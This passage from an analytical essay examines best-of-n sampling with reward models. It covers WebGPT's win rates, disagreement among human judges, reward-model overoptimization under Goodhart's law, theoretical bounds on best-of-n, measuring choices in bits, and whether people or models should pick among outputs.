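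The result changes more if we assume that errors are as likely at large gaps as at small ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed this only for their 10% of random answers, and in the rest of their model errors become rarer as the gap grows. If all errors were independent of the gap, judges would have to answer at random 32% of the time to produce 73% agreement. The ceiling would then be 83%, because judges would be wrong as often about outstanding answers as about mediocre ones.

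The votes that Gooding and Mansoor report make this extreme version unlikely. If a constant error rate produced the 72% agreement, only about one in 3,500 pairs with 22 votes would split 11–11. The summarization dataset has 64,832 judgments, enough for at most about 2,900 such pairs, and most pairs had far fewer votes. Some errors probably do occur at a constant rate, but much of the disagreement must arise because the two outputs are close in quality.

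For some questions, it may also matter little which answer the system returns. In the earlier example with only good and bad outputs, ties kept even a perfect selector below 75%. Suppose that for 30% of WebGPT's questions all 64 answers were equally good and judges chose between them at random. Judges would then have to agree 83% of the time on the other questions to average 73%. The ceiling over all questions would be about 83%, and the selector would look better, because all its wins beyond chance would come from 70% of the questions.

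| Assumption about the judges | Perfect selector's win rate at n = 64 | ρ needed for a 68% win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-curve errors, 73% agreement | 94% | 0.34 |
| Bell-curve errors, 68.6% agreement | 92% | 0.37 |
| Bell-curve errors, 60.4% agreement | 84% | 0.49 |
| Constant error rate, 73% agreement | 83% | 0.42 |
| Bell-curve errors, 30% of questions a toss-up, 73% agreement overall | 83% | 0.44 |

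In the last three rows, a perfect selector would lose about 15 points to noise and toss-ups, roughly half the gap. The selector's errors account for the other half, so it is safer to say that the selector matters a great deal than that it lowers the rate by 26 points.

Ties add some further uncertainty because each counts as half a win, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. If judges had called 20% of WebGPT's comparisons ties, the best-of-64 answers would have won 72.5% of the rest. Ties also affect the agreement rates. Nakano and colleagues gave neutral verdicts half credit, which could make agreement higher or lower than if judges had been forced to choose. Stiennon and colleagues excluded neutral verdicts, which probably removed many of the closest pairs and raised agreement.

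### Error or taste?

Judges can disagree because they want different things, but so far we have counted every disagreement as noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted disagreements in human preference data into ten categories and found that most came from causes such as unclear instructions or differing tastes in style. They argue that treating disagreement as simple noise is a mistake.

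One of Stiennon and colleagues' examples shows how this happens. A bride-to-be whose mother had left when she was 14 wrote about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress and about problems with her bridal party. One summary covered both worries, but wrongly claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate, but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labelers preferred the first and three the second. The instructions told them to give more weight to how well a summary represents the post than to its accuracy, but added that there were no hard and fast rules, so careful labelers could disagree.

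The bell-curve model gives the same win rate whether judges disagree because of random error or stable tastes, as long as the selector has no information about who will judge. Such a selector can only choose by average preference, so each judge's departures from the average act as noise. If the disagreement comes from taste, a selector trained on each judge's preferences could approach a 98.5% win rate with the same judges, whereas with random error even a perfect selector stays at 94% until the judging improves.

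The summarization data suggest that people can resolve much of the disagreement. Taking the majority verdict of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers agreed with each other between 65% and 80% of the time without discussion, and about 95% of the time when they discussed the comparisons. Some had probably missed a detail that a colleague pointed out. But discussion can also persuade people to adopt a shared standard, so the higher agreement doesn't prove that the original disagreements were errors.

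### What data would settle it

The most useful experiment would have many people compare each best-of-64 answer with a single draw. A majority vote cancels most of the noise in individual judgments. If judge noise caused most of the gap, the win rate by majority vote would climb towards 98.5%. If the bell-curve model is right about the selector, the win rate would rise only from 68% to about 72%. Even with a constant error rate, it would reach only about 77%. Having nine judges for each of 200 pairs would take about 300 hours at WebGPT's pace. The standard error would be about 3 points, which is small enough to tell 72% from 98.5% but not from 77%.

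Having the same person judge the same pair twice, some weeks apart, would distinguish random errors from differences in taste. Judges with stable tastes would repeat almost all of their own verdicts even if they disagreed with colleagues, while judges who made random errors would contradict their own earlier verdicts about as often as they contradicted someone else's.

Researchers could find out where the reward model fails by checking how often it agrees with a majority of judges on random pairs of answers from the base model, and on pairs drawn from the answers it scores highest. High agreement on the random pairs and low agreement on the top-scoring pairs would mean that the reward model can filter out bad answers but can't rank good ones. Such errors, added up across all 64 answers, would then explain the low win rate without assuming that the reward model is as crude a selector as ROUGE.

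## How fast does human-judged value level off, and does it fall?

The gains from best-of-n can level off in three senses. The win rate can approach its ceiling of 100%. Each doubling of n can improve quality by less than the one before. Or quality can start to fall, which researchers call overoptimization.

Under ideal conditions, the win rate against a single draw is close to its ceiling by n = 64, but an output chosen from twice as many draws still wins two-thirds of direct comparisons. In the bell-curve model from the previous section, the average quality of a perfect selector's choices never falls as n grows, but the gain from each doubling slowly shrinks, from 0.56 standard deviations for the first to 0.27 for the sixth and 0.20 for the tenth. The larger pool keeps winning two-thirds of the time because best-of-n outputs also become more alike in quality as n grows, so a smaller gap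 is enough to win.

WebGPT's 68% win rate is well below 83%, the lowest ceiling estimated for its judges, so if the win rate stopped rising soon after n = 64, the ceiling would not be the reason.

### What 68% at n = 64 implies for larger n

With a = 0.20, the value that fits WebGPT's 68%, the bell-curve model predicts win rates of about 58% at n = 4, 64% at n = 16, 68% at n = 64, 71% at n = 256 and 74% at n = 1,024.

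In this case the win rate keeps rising, but slowly. Reaching 80% would take about 40,000 draws, and reaching 90% would take several billion. Doubling n from 64 to 128 would raise the win rate by less than 2 points, and best-of-128 would beat best-of-64 only 52% of the time. A team that tested both values of n could easily conclude that the gains had ended.

The model is built to match the result at n = 64, so only other values of n can test it. Nakano and colleagues give no exact win rates for n = 4 and n = 16, and OpenAI's remark that best-of-4 gave a significant boost fits 58% and 63% equally well. Even exact rates might not show the shape of the curve, because if each had a standard error of 2 points, the predicted rise from 64% to 68% would be only 1.4 times the standard error of the difference.

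### Why more draws can make the result worse

The bell-curve model can't predict a fall like the one seen with ROUGE, because it assumes that the selector is equally reliable at every level of quality. As n grows, best-of-n depends more on the selector's highest scores. Half of the picks come from the top 1.1% of outputs by selector score at n = 64, and from the top 0.07% at n = 1,024.

Suppose people prefer the outputs a selector scores in its top 1% to a random draw 70% of the time on average, but prefer those in its top 0.01% only 55% of the time. As n grows, the win rate rises towards 70% and then falls towards 55%.

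Gao and colleagues discuss two ways that selecting on an imperfect score goes wrong. Both are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

In the milder form, the score is true quality plus independent noise, so selection favours high noise as well as high quality. If both follow bell curves, the amount by which an output's expected quality exceeds the average is a fixed share of the amount by which its score does. That share is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which equals ρ² in the bell-curve model. For WebGPT's estimated ρ of 0.34, the share is 12%, so an answer that scores 10 points above average is on average 1.2 points better. This kind of noise makes selection inefficient but never lowers expected quality.

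In the more serious form, the selector picks outputs unlike those it was trained on. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because that was true of every answer it saw. The top-scoring answer in a large pool can then be so long that the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think failures like this cause most of the decline in their experiments, though noise that doesn't fit their assumptions could also contribute.

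### A law for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the decline using preferences simulated by their 6-billion-parameter gold model. This model scored 100,000 pairs of outputs and labelled the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. The team trained selectors with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs. The base model answered a wide range of written instructions.

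For best-of-n, the average gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here KL is the divergence from the base model, log n − (n − 1)/n, and the base model's average score is 0. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

The team chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats). When they then tested it with n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats), it predicted the new results well.

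The curve is flat near its peak. The score makes three-quarters of its total gain by half the peak's value of d, and it returns to zero only at twice the peak's value. If the peak were at n = 64, about 5 draws would give three-quarters of the gain, and best-of-n selection would remain better than a single draw until n reached about 900,000.

Larger selectors had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before value fell. More training data also helped, although selectors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger base model gained less from selection, but its value peaked at almost the same KL divergence. WebGPT's selector was far larger than any in these experiments, which suggests a late peak, but it was trained on noisy human judgments instead of perfectly consistent ones.

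The bell-curve model is nearly the same as Gao and colleagues' law with β = 0. From n = 2 to n = 1,024, the average highest score is about 1.3 times d, so expected quality rises almost in proportion to d. We can therefore draw two curves through WebGPT's 68%, one with β = 0 and one with β chosen so that quality peaks at n = 64. This treats the gold score as quality on the bell-curve scale, so the numbers are only illustrative.

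| n | Win rate with β = 0 | Win rate with a peak at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58% | 63% |
| 16 | 64% | 67% |
| 64 | 68% | 68% |
| 256 | 71% | 67% |
| 1,024 | 74% | 66% |
| 60,000 | 80% | 57% |

A single measurement at n = 64 can't show whether human-judged value is still rising or has peaked. The two curves differ by about 5 points at n = 4 and about 8 at n = 1,024.

### The judge in these experiments is not a person

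One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a small selector picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored above "A sponge", though most people would presumably choose the sponge.

The gold model's score is only an approximation of human preference. Gao and colleagues note that their setup leaves out a second source of overoptimization, the gap between what labelers choose and what people want. They also say that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the simulation unrealistic. In a footnote, they report that results in the WebGPT environment looked similar, but they don't publish those curves.

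Khalaf and colleagues found declines in a similar simulation with a different gold model, trained on human preferences. They used selectors with 44 million parameters and 12,600 answers to each prompt. In the runs they plot, they made a quarter of the selector's training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

Their paper also contains a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise, fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. This holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the selector's score rises. In that case, a team that saw average quality rise and then fall would know that it had passed the best n. But the theorem is stated for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. For example, suppose an output at the selector's percentile u has true quality u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰/2. Average quality then peaks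 at 0.53 when n = 3, falls to 0.31 around n = 50, and climbs back to 0.46 by n = 1,000.

### What theory guarantees about an imperfect selector

Sriraman and Block analyse win rate directly. They assume a judge who makes no errors and a selector that disagrees with the judge on a share ε of random pairs. Best-of-n returns any given output at most n times as often as the base model does, so it can make the selector's errors at most n times as common. By the selector's own ranking, best-of-n wins n/(n+1) of the time. By the judge's ranking, it must therefore win at least

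n/(n+1) − nε.

If ε is 1%, this guaranteed minimum win rate is highest at n = 9, where it is 81%. It falls to 34% at n = 64 and reaches zero soon after.

An example shows that such a collapse is possible. Suppose a selector ranks outputs perfectly, except that it puts the worst 0.5% at the top. It still agrees with the judge on 99% of random pairs. But as n grows, the pool is more likely to contain one of these bad outputs, which the selector then picks. The win rate is 79% at n = 4, peaks at 87% around n = 13, and then falls to 72% at n = 64, 28% at n = 256 and 1% at n = 1,024.

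Sriraman and Block's full result compares best-of-n with any other way of choosing outputs. Best-of-n can fall short in win rate because the selector makes errors, which matter more as n grows, and because the n draws may contain nothing as good as the rival method's outputs, which becomes less likely as n grows. With the right n, best-of-n is close to optimal. In the worst case, no method that only draws and scores outputs can do better by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

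They also propose a variant that draws N outputs and returns a random one from the top 1/M, instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. With N = 1,024 and M = 16, it picks at random from the top 64. In the example above, about 8% of those are bad, so the variant wins about 89% of the time, compared with 1% for best-of-1,024. Drawing more outputs doesn't lower this rate, because the share of bad outputs in the top sixteenth stays the same.

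The choice of M still matters. With M = 64, about a third of the top outputs in the example are bad, and the win rate drops to about 68%. The variant also does worse than ordinary best-of-n when bad outputs don't get high scores. If WebGPT's selector followed the bell-curve model, the variant with M = 16 would win about 65% of the time at N = 1,024, compared with 74% for ordinary best-of-n. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a fall at large n is not a concern.

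### Average reward or win rate?

Sriraman and Block were responding to a less favourable analysis by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* studied average true reward instead of win rate, and measured the selector's error as the average squared difference between its scores and the true ones. It proved that best-of-n can do worse than the best possible method even with an ideal n. If the typical error is ε, best-of-n's shortfall in average true reward can be on the order of ε^(2/3), while the best method's is on the order of ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 gives shortfalls of 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the best method.

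One alternative to best-of-n sets a score threshold and picks one of the outputs above it, each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. The highest-scoring output is therefore the most likely pick, but not a certain one. The method's guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows.

The two analyses reach different conclusions because rare outputs can strongly affect average reward. Suppose a system's answer is 1 point better than the opponent's in 99 comparisons and 200 points worse in the hundredth. It wins 99% of the comparisons, but its average is about 1 point lower than the opponent's. The win rate may be enough for casual questions, but a medical assistant that occasionally gives a disastrous answer needs a measure that reflects how bad the answer is.

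When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and best-of-n is close to optimal with the right n in both analyses. In both, it can also get worse when n is too large.

Neither analysis predicts where a real selector will peak. The bell-curve model implies that a selector with ρ = 0.34 disagrees with a noiseless judge on 39% of pairs. At that rate, the formula above gives no useful guarantee at any n, yet WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won 68% of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also argues that real reward models may not fail in the worst possible way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, says only that a larger n may increase the risk of exploiting a reward model's errors.

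In Huang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the reward model used for selection. Mistral 7B wrote 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem, and one was selected. Selecting with the weakest of four reward models lowered accuracy by 12% relative to no selection, while selecting with the strongest for this task raised it by 64%. Their cautious method raised accuracy by 4% with the weakest model, but by only 53% with the strongest. These experiments measured whether answers were correct, so they don't show what people would prefer.

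### Why human evaluations haven't settled it

Most of the human evaluations described earlier stop at or below n = 64. Stiennon and colleagues tested n up to 2,048, but the decline they found with ROUGE is weak evidence of when a modern reward model would start to fail.

Cost is a large part of the problem. Suppose a team wants to know whether the win rate against a single draw rises from 68% at n = 64 to 71% at n = 256, as the bell-curve model predicts. The number of comparisons needed at each n is roughly

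(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 68% and 71%, the answer is about 3,700 comparisons at each n. At ten minutes per comparison, the pace of WebGPT's judges, the whole test would take some 1,200 hours. A smaller study that found no significant difference couldn't rule out continued growth.

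A large drop is easier to detect. Telling a drop to 60% from a steady 68% takes about 560 comparisons at each n, or a little under 190 hours in total. If the win rate keeps growing, testing a much larger n also makes the change easier to detect. Telling 68% at n = 64 from the predicted 74% at n = 1,024 takes about 900 comparisons at each n, or 300 hours in total.

Comparing best-of-1,024 directly with best-of-64 would take even fewer comparisons, because it avoids measuring each one separately against a single draw. The bell-curve model, with WebGPT's estimated selector and judges, predicts that best-of-1,024 would win about 57% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% takes about 360 comparisons, or 60 hours. If quality peaked at n = 64, as in the second curve above, best-of-1,024 would win slightly less than half the time. None of the evaluations described earlier reports such a comparison.

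## What is one choice among k options worth?

Best-of-64 generates 64 answers and chooses one. When all k options are equally likely to be chosen, identifying the chosen one takes log₂ k bits, so a choice among 4 carries 2 bits of information and a choice among 64 carries 6. But this number depends only on k, so it would be the same if the selector had chosen at random.

KL divergence measures how far the choice moves the output from what the base model normally writes. The usual formula gives 0.9 bits for a choice among 4 outputs and 4.6 bits for a choice among 64. These figures are below log₂ k because only outputs at the very top of the ranking become k times as common.

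The base-2 logarithm of the win odds measures how much the judges value the choice. An ideal selector wins at odds of k to 1, so its choice is worth log₂ k bits on this scale too. WebGPT's best-of-64 answers won 68% of the time, which is odds of 2.1 to 1, or 1.1 bits.

| How the system picks one of 64 | Information | KL divergence | Win odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own noiseless ranking | 6 bits | 4.6 bits | 6 bits |
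| WebGPT's reward model | 6 bits | 4.6 bits | 1.1 bits |
| First in alphabetical order | 6 bits | 4.6 bits | 0 bits |
| At random | 6 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Picking the alphabetically first of k answers changes the output as much as picking the best of k. Almost every chosen answer would begin with "A", but people would like them no better than before if the first letter is unrelated to quality. WebGPT's reward model was a much better criterion than alphabetical order, but using it to choose one answer out of 64, which is 6 bits of choice, added only 1.1 bits to the win odds, making them about 2.1 to 1.

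Each bit of win odds is a doubling of the odds. Unlike information, win odds measured in bits can be negative. GopherCite's answers won 41.7% of comparisons with popular Reddit answers, which is about −0.5 bits. Information still limits what a choice can be worth, so a choice among k options is worth at most log₂ k bits of win odds against a fresh draw from the same model.

### Bits depend on whose ranking you use

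Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It is the number of times you would have to halve the set of all possible outcomes to get down to the share that are at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the share is a quarter, which takes two halvings, or 2 bits.

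The number of bits depends on which ranking is used. WebGPT's best-of-64 answer is typically in the top 1.5% of the base model's answers as ranked by the reward model, which is about 6 bits. The bell-curve model puts the same answer around the 72nd percentile by the judges' average preference, which is 1.8 bits. A median answer already has 1 bit on this scale.

How much a choice among several images is worth can depend on who judges the result. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compared a single image from a model trained by reinforcement learning with one picked from 8 images from a base model. An automatic picker took the first of the 8 that two automatic judges both passed as correct. Those judges found the picked image correct for 68.8% of prompts and the trained model's image for 66.8%, so by their verdicts one choice among 8 was worth about as much as the training. People found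 the picked image correct for 69.8% of prompts, but the trained model's image for 79.1%. The automatic judges had rejected about a sixth of the trained model's images that people considered correct. On prompts that didn't specify a position, people rated the picked image and the trained model's image about equally.

The bits can also mislead when everyone agrees on the ranking. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that Yudkowsky's number reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. Win odds have the same limitation, since a tiny improvement counts as a full win if the judge can see it.

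In the bell-curve model, a perfect selector's first bit is a choice between two outputs, which raises quality by 0.56 standard deviations. The second bit adds 0.47, the third 0.39 and the fourth about a third of a standard deviation. The fourth bit requires reading eight more outputs, each of which adds about 0.04 standard deviations.

### When a person chooses

A person, rather than the reward model, could read the k outputs and choose one. That person would make the same kind of mistakes as the judge. WebGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Under the bell-curve model, this implies a correlation of about 0.81 between one person's impression of an answer and its quality, compared with an estimated 0.34 for WebGPT's reward model.

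| k | Information | Perfect selector's gain in quality | Ideal win rate | One person's pick, judged by another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.56 | 67% | 61% |
| 4 | 2 bits | 1.03 | 80% | 70% |
| 8 | 3 bits | 1.42 | 89% | 76% |
| 16 | 4 bits | 1.77 | 94% | 82% |

At k = 16, the judge's errors alone would lower the win rate from 94% to 88%, and the chooser's errors lower it further, to 82%. One person's pick from 16 is about as good as a perfect pick from 8.

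A person's pick from 4 answers would therefore win 70% of comparisons, about the same as the 68% won by the WebGPT reward model's pick from 64. The 70% figure depends on how often people agree. If they agreed only 68.6% of the time, as labelers did on summaries from one model, the pick from 4 would win about 66% of comparisons.

The chooser may gain more than another judge can see. Suppose the young man who is going to the beach picks one of four summaries of his post. He might pick the one that mentions the cold water because he is worried about it. If a stranger thinks that detail wastes space, the stranger's judgment counts as a loss, even though the young man got the summary he wanted.

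If all disagreement between people came from stable differences in taste, a person's pick would beat a newly sampled summary 80% of the time by that person's own judgment. If it all came from random error, the rate would be 70%, because the person would misjudge the same summaries differently on another day. If each accounted for half the variance, the rate would be about 75%.

### What happened when people chose headlines

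In an experiment with news headlines, people's picks did worse than headlines no one had picked. For *Harnessing the Power of LLMs* (2023), Ding, Smith-Renner and colleagues hired 40 freelancers with experience in journalism, editing or writing. Ten of them read 20 news articles and chose one of three headlines that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated for each. The others either wrote headlines by hand or had more ways to steer the model. Another 20 freelancers then ranked six headlines per article, including one that GPT-3.5 had produced with no human involvement and the article's published headline.

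| How the headline was made | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Published headline | 3.2 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 3.2 |
| Person chose keywords, then 1 of 3 headlines | 3.4 |
| Same, and could edit the result | 3.4 |
| Person chose 1 of 3 headlines | 3.7 |
| Person wrote it | 3.8 |

Based on the counts of each rank, a picked headline would place above an unpicked one 41% of the time if we drew one ranking of each at random and counted ties as half. That equals win odds of about −0.5 bits, from a choice that carried up to 1.6 bits of information. An ideal selector would win 75% of the time with three options, and the bell-curve model predicts about 66% for a person.

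Luck probably explains some of this. There was only one unpicked headline per article, so the result for GPT-3.5 alone is based on just 20 headlines, though each got about 20 rankings. With perfectly consistent judges, a sample of 20 headlines would give the win rate a standard error of about 6 points. That is too small to explain a shortfall of 25 points, but it makes the reported significance level (p < 0.01) look too strong.

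The unpicked headlines may also have been generated differently from the options people chose among. If GPT-3.5 wrote the three options in a single response, they could have been worse on average than a headline it wrote alone, and picking the best might have made up only part of the difference. Comparing each picked headline with the two the person rejected would have avoided this problem.

The choosers may also have had poor judgment, or different tastes from the evaluators. Both groups had the same written criteria, which covered taste, attractiveness, clarity and truth. But the choosers had an hour for all 20 articles, and after reading an article they may not have thought hard about which of three acceptable headlines was best.

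When people chose keywords for the model to emphasize and then picked from three headlines, the result ranked above one picked without keywords about 55% of the time. Keywords change what the model generates, so the person isn't limited to the three headlines it would otherwise offer. Choosing them took little extra time, and picking a headline with or without keywords was much faster than writing or editing one. But even the headlines made with keywords did no better than those by GPT-3.5 alone.

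Researchers often assume that a person will choose better than a model. For example, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) had its first author pick the best of a language model's research ideas by hand, rather than use an automatic ranker, to estimate how good AI ideas could be. The headline experiment is a reason to test this assumption, but it doesn't show that people generally choose badly.

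Other evidence is mixed and less precise. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) describes a study by Köbis and Mossink that used GPT-2 poems to examine, among other things, the effect of keeping people "in the loop". According to *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers' quality ratings differed only slightly between poems with and without human intervention. In *AI-Augmented Brainwriting* (2024), groups brainstormed with a language model and then chose their final ideas. Experts, novices and GPT-4 all rated the chosen ideas above the average idea in most cases. This suggests the groups chose better than chance, though a deliberate choice should at least beat the average.

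### The cost of reading

Finding the best of 64 answers by comparing two at a time and keeping the better one takes 63 comparisons. At WebGPT's pace of ten minutes per comparison, that is ten and a half hours for one question. Nakano and colleagues report that their contractors took about 15 minutes to research and write an answer themselves, so one person could have written about 42 answers in the same time.

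At this pace, choosing between even two drafts takes a person 10 minutes, and the chosen draft wins 61% of comparisons with a fresh draw. Writing an answer takes 15 minutes and wins 63%, based on the earlier estimate that a single WebGPT draw beats a human answer 37% of the time. Choosing among four drafts wins 70% but takes half an hour. A better base model makes choosing more attractive, because it improves the drafts but not the person's own writing.

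Ten minutes per comparison may be an overestimate for someone choosing an answer for their own use, because each comparison after the first involves only one new answer, and a casual reader won't check every reference. But even at five minutes per answer, reading all 64 would take more than five hours. Reading three headlines takes only a few seconds, so for headlines the number of options matters much less than how well the person chooses.

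People can also compare answers to train a reward model, which then chooses without them. WebGPT's reward model was trained on about 16,000 comparisons. Picking one of four answers by hand takes three comparisons, so 16,000 comparisons would cover about 5,300 questions at a similar win rate. For more questions than that, a reward model takes less human time, but the system has to generate 64 answers per question instead of 4.

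The pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a similar point about images in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*. He estimated how many bits of his preference went into one illustration made with the image generator Midjourney. Five to ten rounds of choosing among four images contributed fewer than 20 bits, about as much as a prompt of eight words. More than 9,000 earlier ratings, which Midjourney uses to adapt its images to a user's taste, contributed up to 13 bits. Those ratings took far more work than one illustration, but they help with every later image without any further work.

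Gwern treats all these figures as upper bounds because many of his choices were predictable. If three of four images have mangled hands and a viewer picks the fourth 97% of the time, the choice carries only about 0.24 bits of information, compared with 2 bits if all four were equally likely to be picked. The viewer still gets a much better image. But almost anyone would have made the same choice, and a better model could have made it too. Gwern estimates that he wasted about 25 bits on selection and repairs like this.

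### A model first, then a person

A reward model can discard most of the outputs and leave a person a short list. If it cuts 64 answers to 4 and the person picks one, the model supplies 4 of the 6 bits and the person the other 2. The person makes 3 comparisons instead of 63, and those 3 take half an hour at WebGPT's pace.

Under the bell-curve model, with WebGPT's estimated correlation of 0.34, the reward model's top four answers would be roughly 0.65 standard deviations better on average than a random answer. The person's choice among them would add about 0.78 more. The final answer would beat a new random answer about 81% of the time, compared with 68% for the reward model alone and 70% for a person choosing among four random answers. To do as well without the reward model, the person would need to read about 16 answers.

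The person's 2 bits are worth more than the reward model's 4 here because the person has the better criterion. A weak selector's top four answers also vary in quality almost as much as four random ones, so the person's choice among them still matters. If the reward model's correlation were 0.8, the short list would average about 1.5 standard deviations above a random draw, and the person's choice would add a little under 0.5.

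These figures assume that the person and the reward model make unrelated errors. A reward model trained on people's choices probably shares some of their errors, so the person would be less likely to notice when an answer was shortlisted for the wrong reason, and their choice would add less.

The brainstorming study gives some evidence that a model can do the first round of selection. Experts' ratings agreed with GPT-4's almost as closely as with novices' (agreement coefficients of 0.556 and 0.602). The experts' four favourite ideas were all in the top half of GPT-4's ranking, so discarding the bottom half would have halved the reading without losing any of them. A much shorter list would have been riskier, because only one of the four is reported near the very top of GPT-4's ranking, in second place.

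The short list also has to be long enough to include some good answers when the reward model makes serious errors. In the earlier example, the selector ranks everything correctly, except that it puts the worst 0.5% of outputs at the top. About 5 of 1,024 draws are then bad, and they fill a short list of four about three-quarters of the time, leaving the person nothing good to choose. A list of 16 would usually contain about 11 excellent answers, and anyone who could recognize a terrible answer would pick one of the excellent ones.
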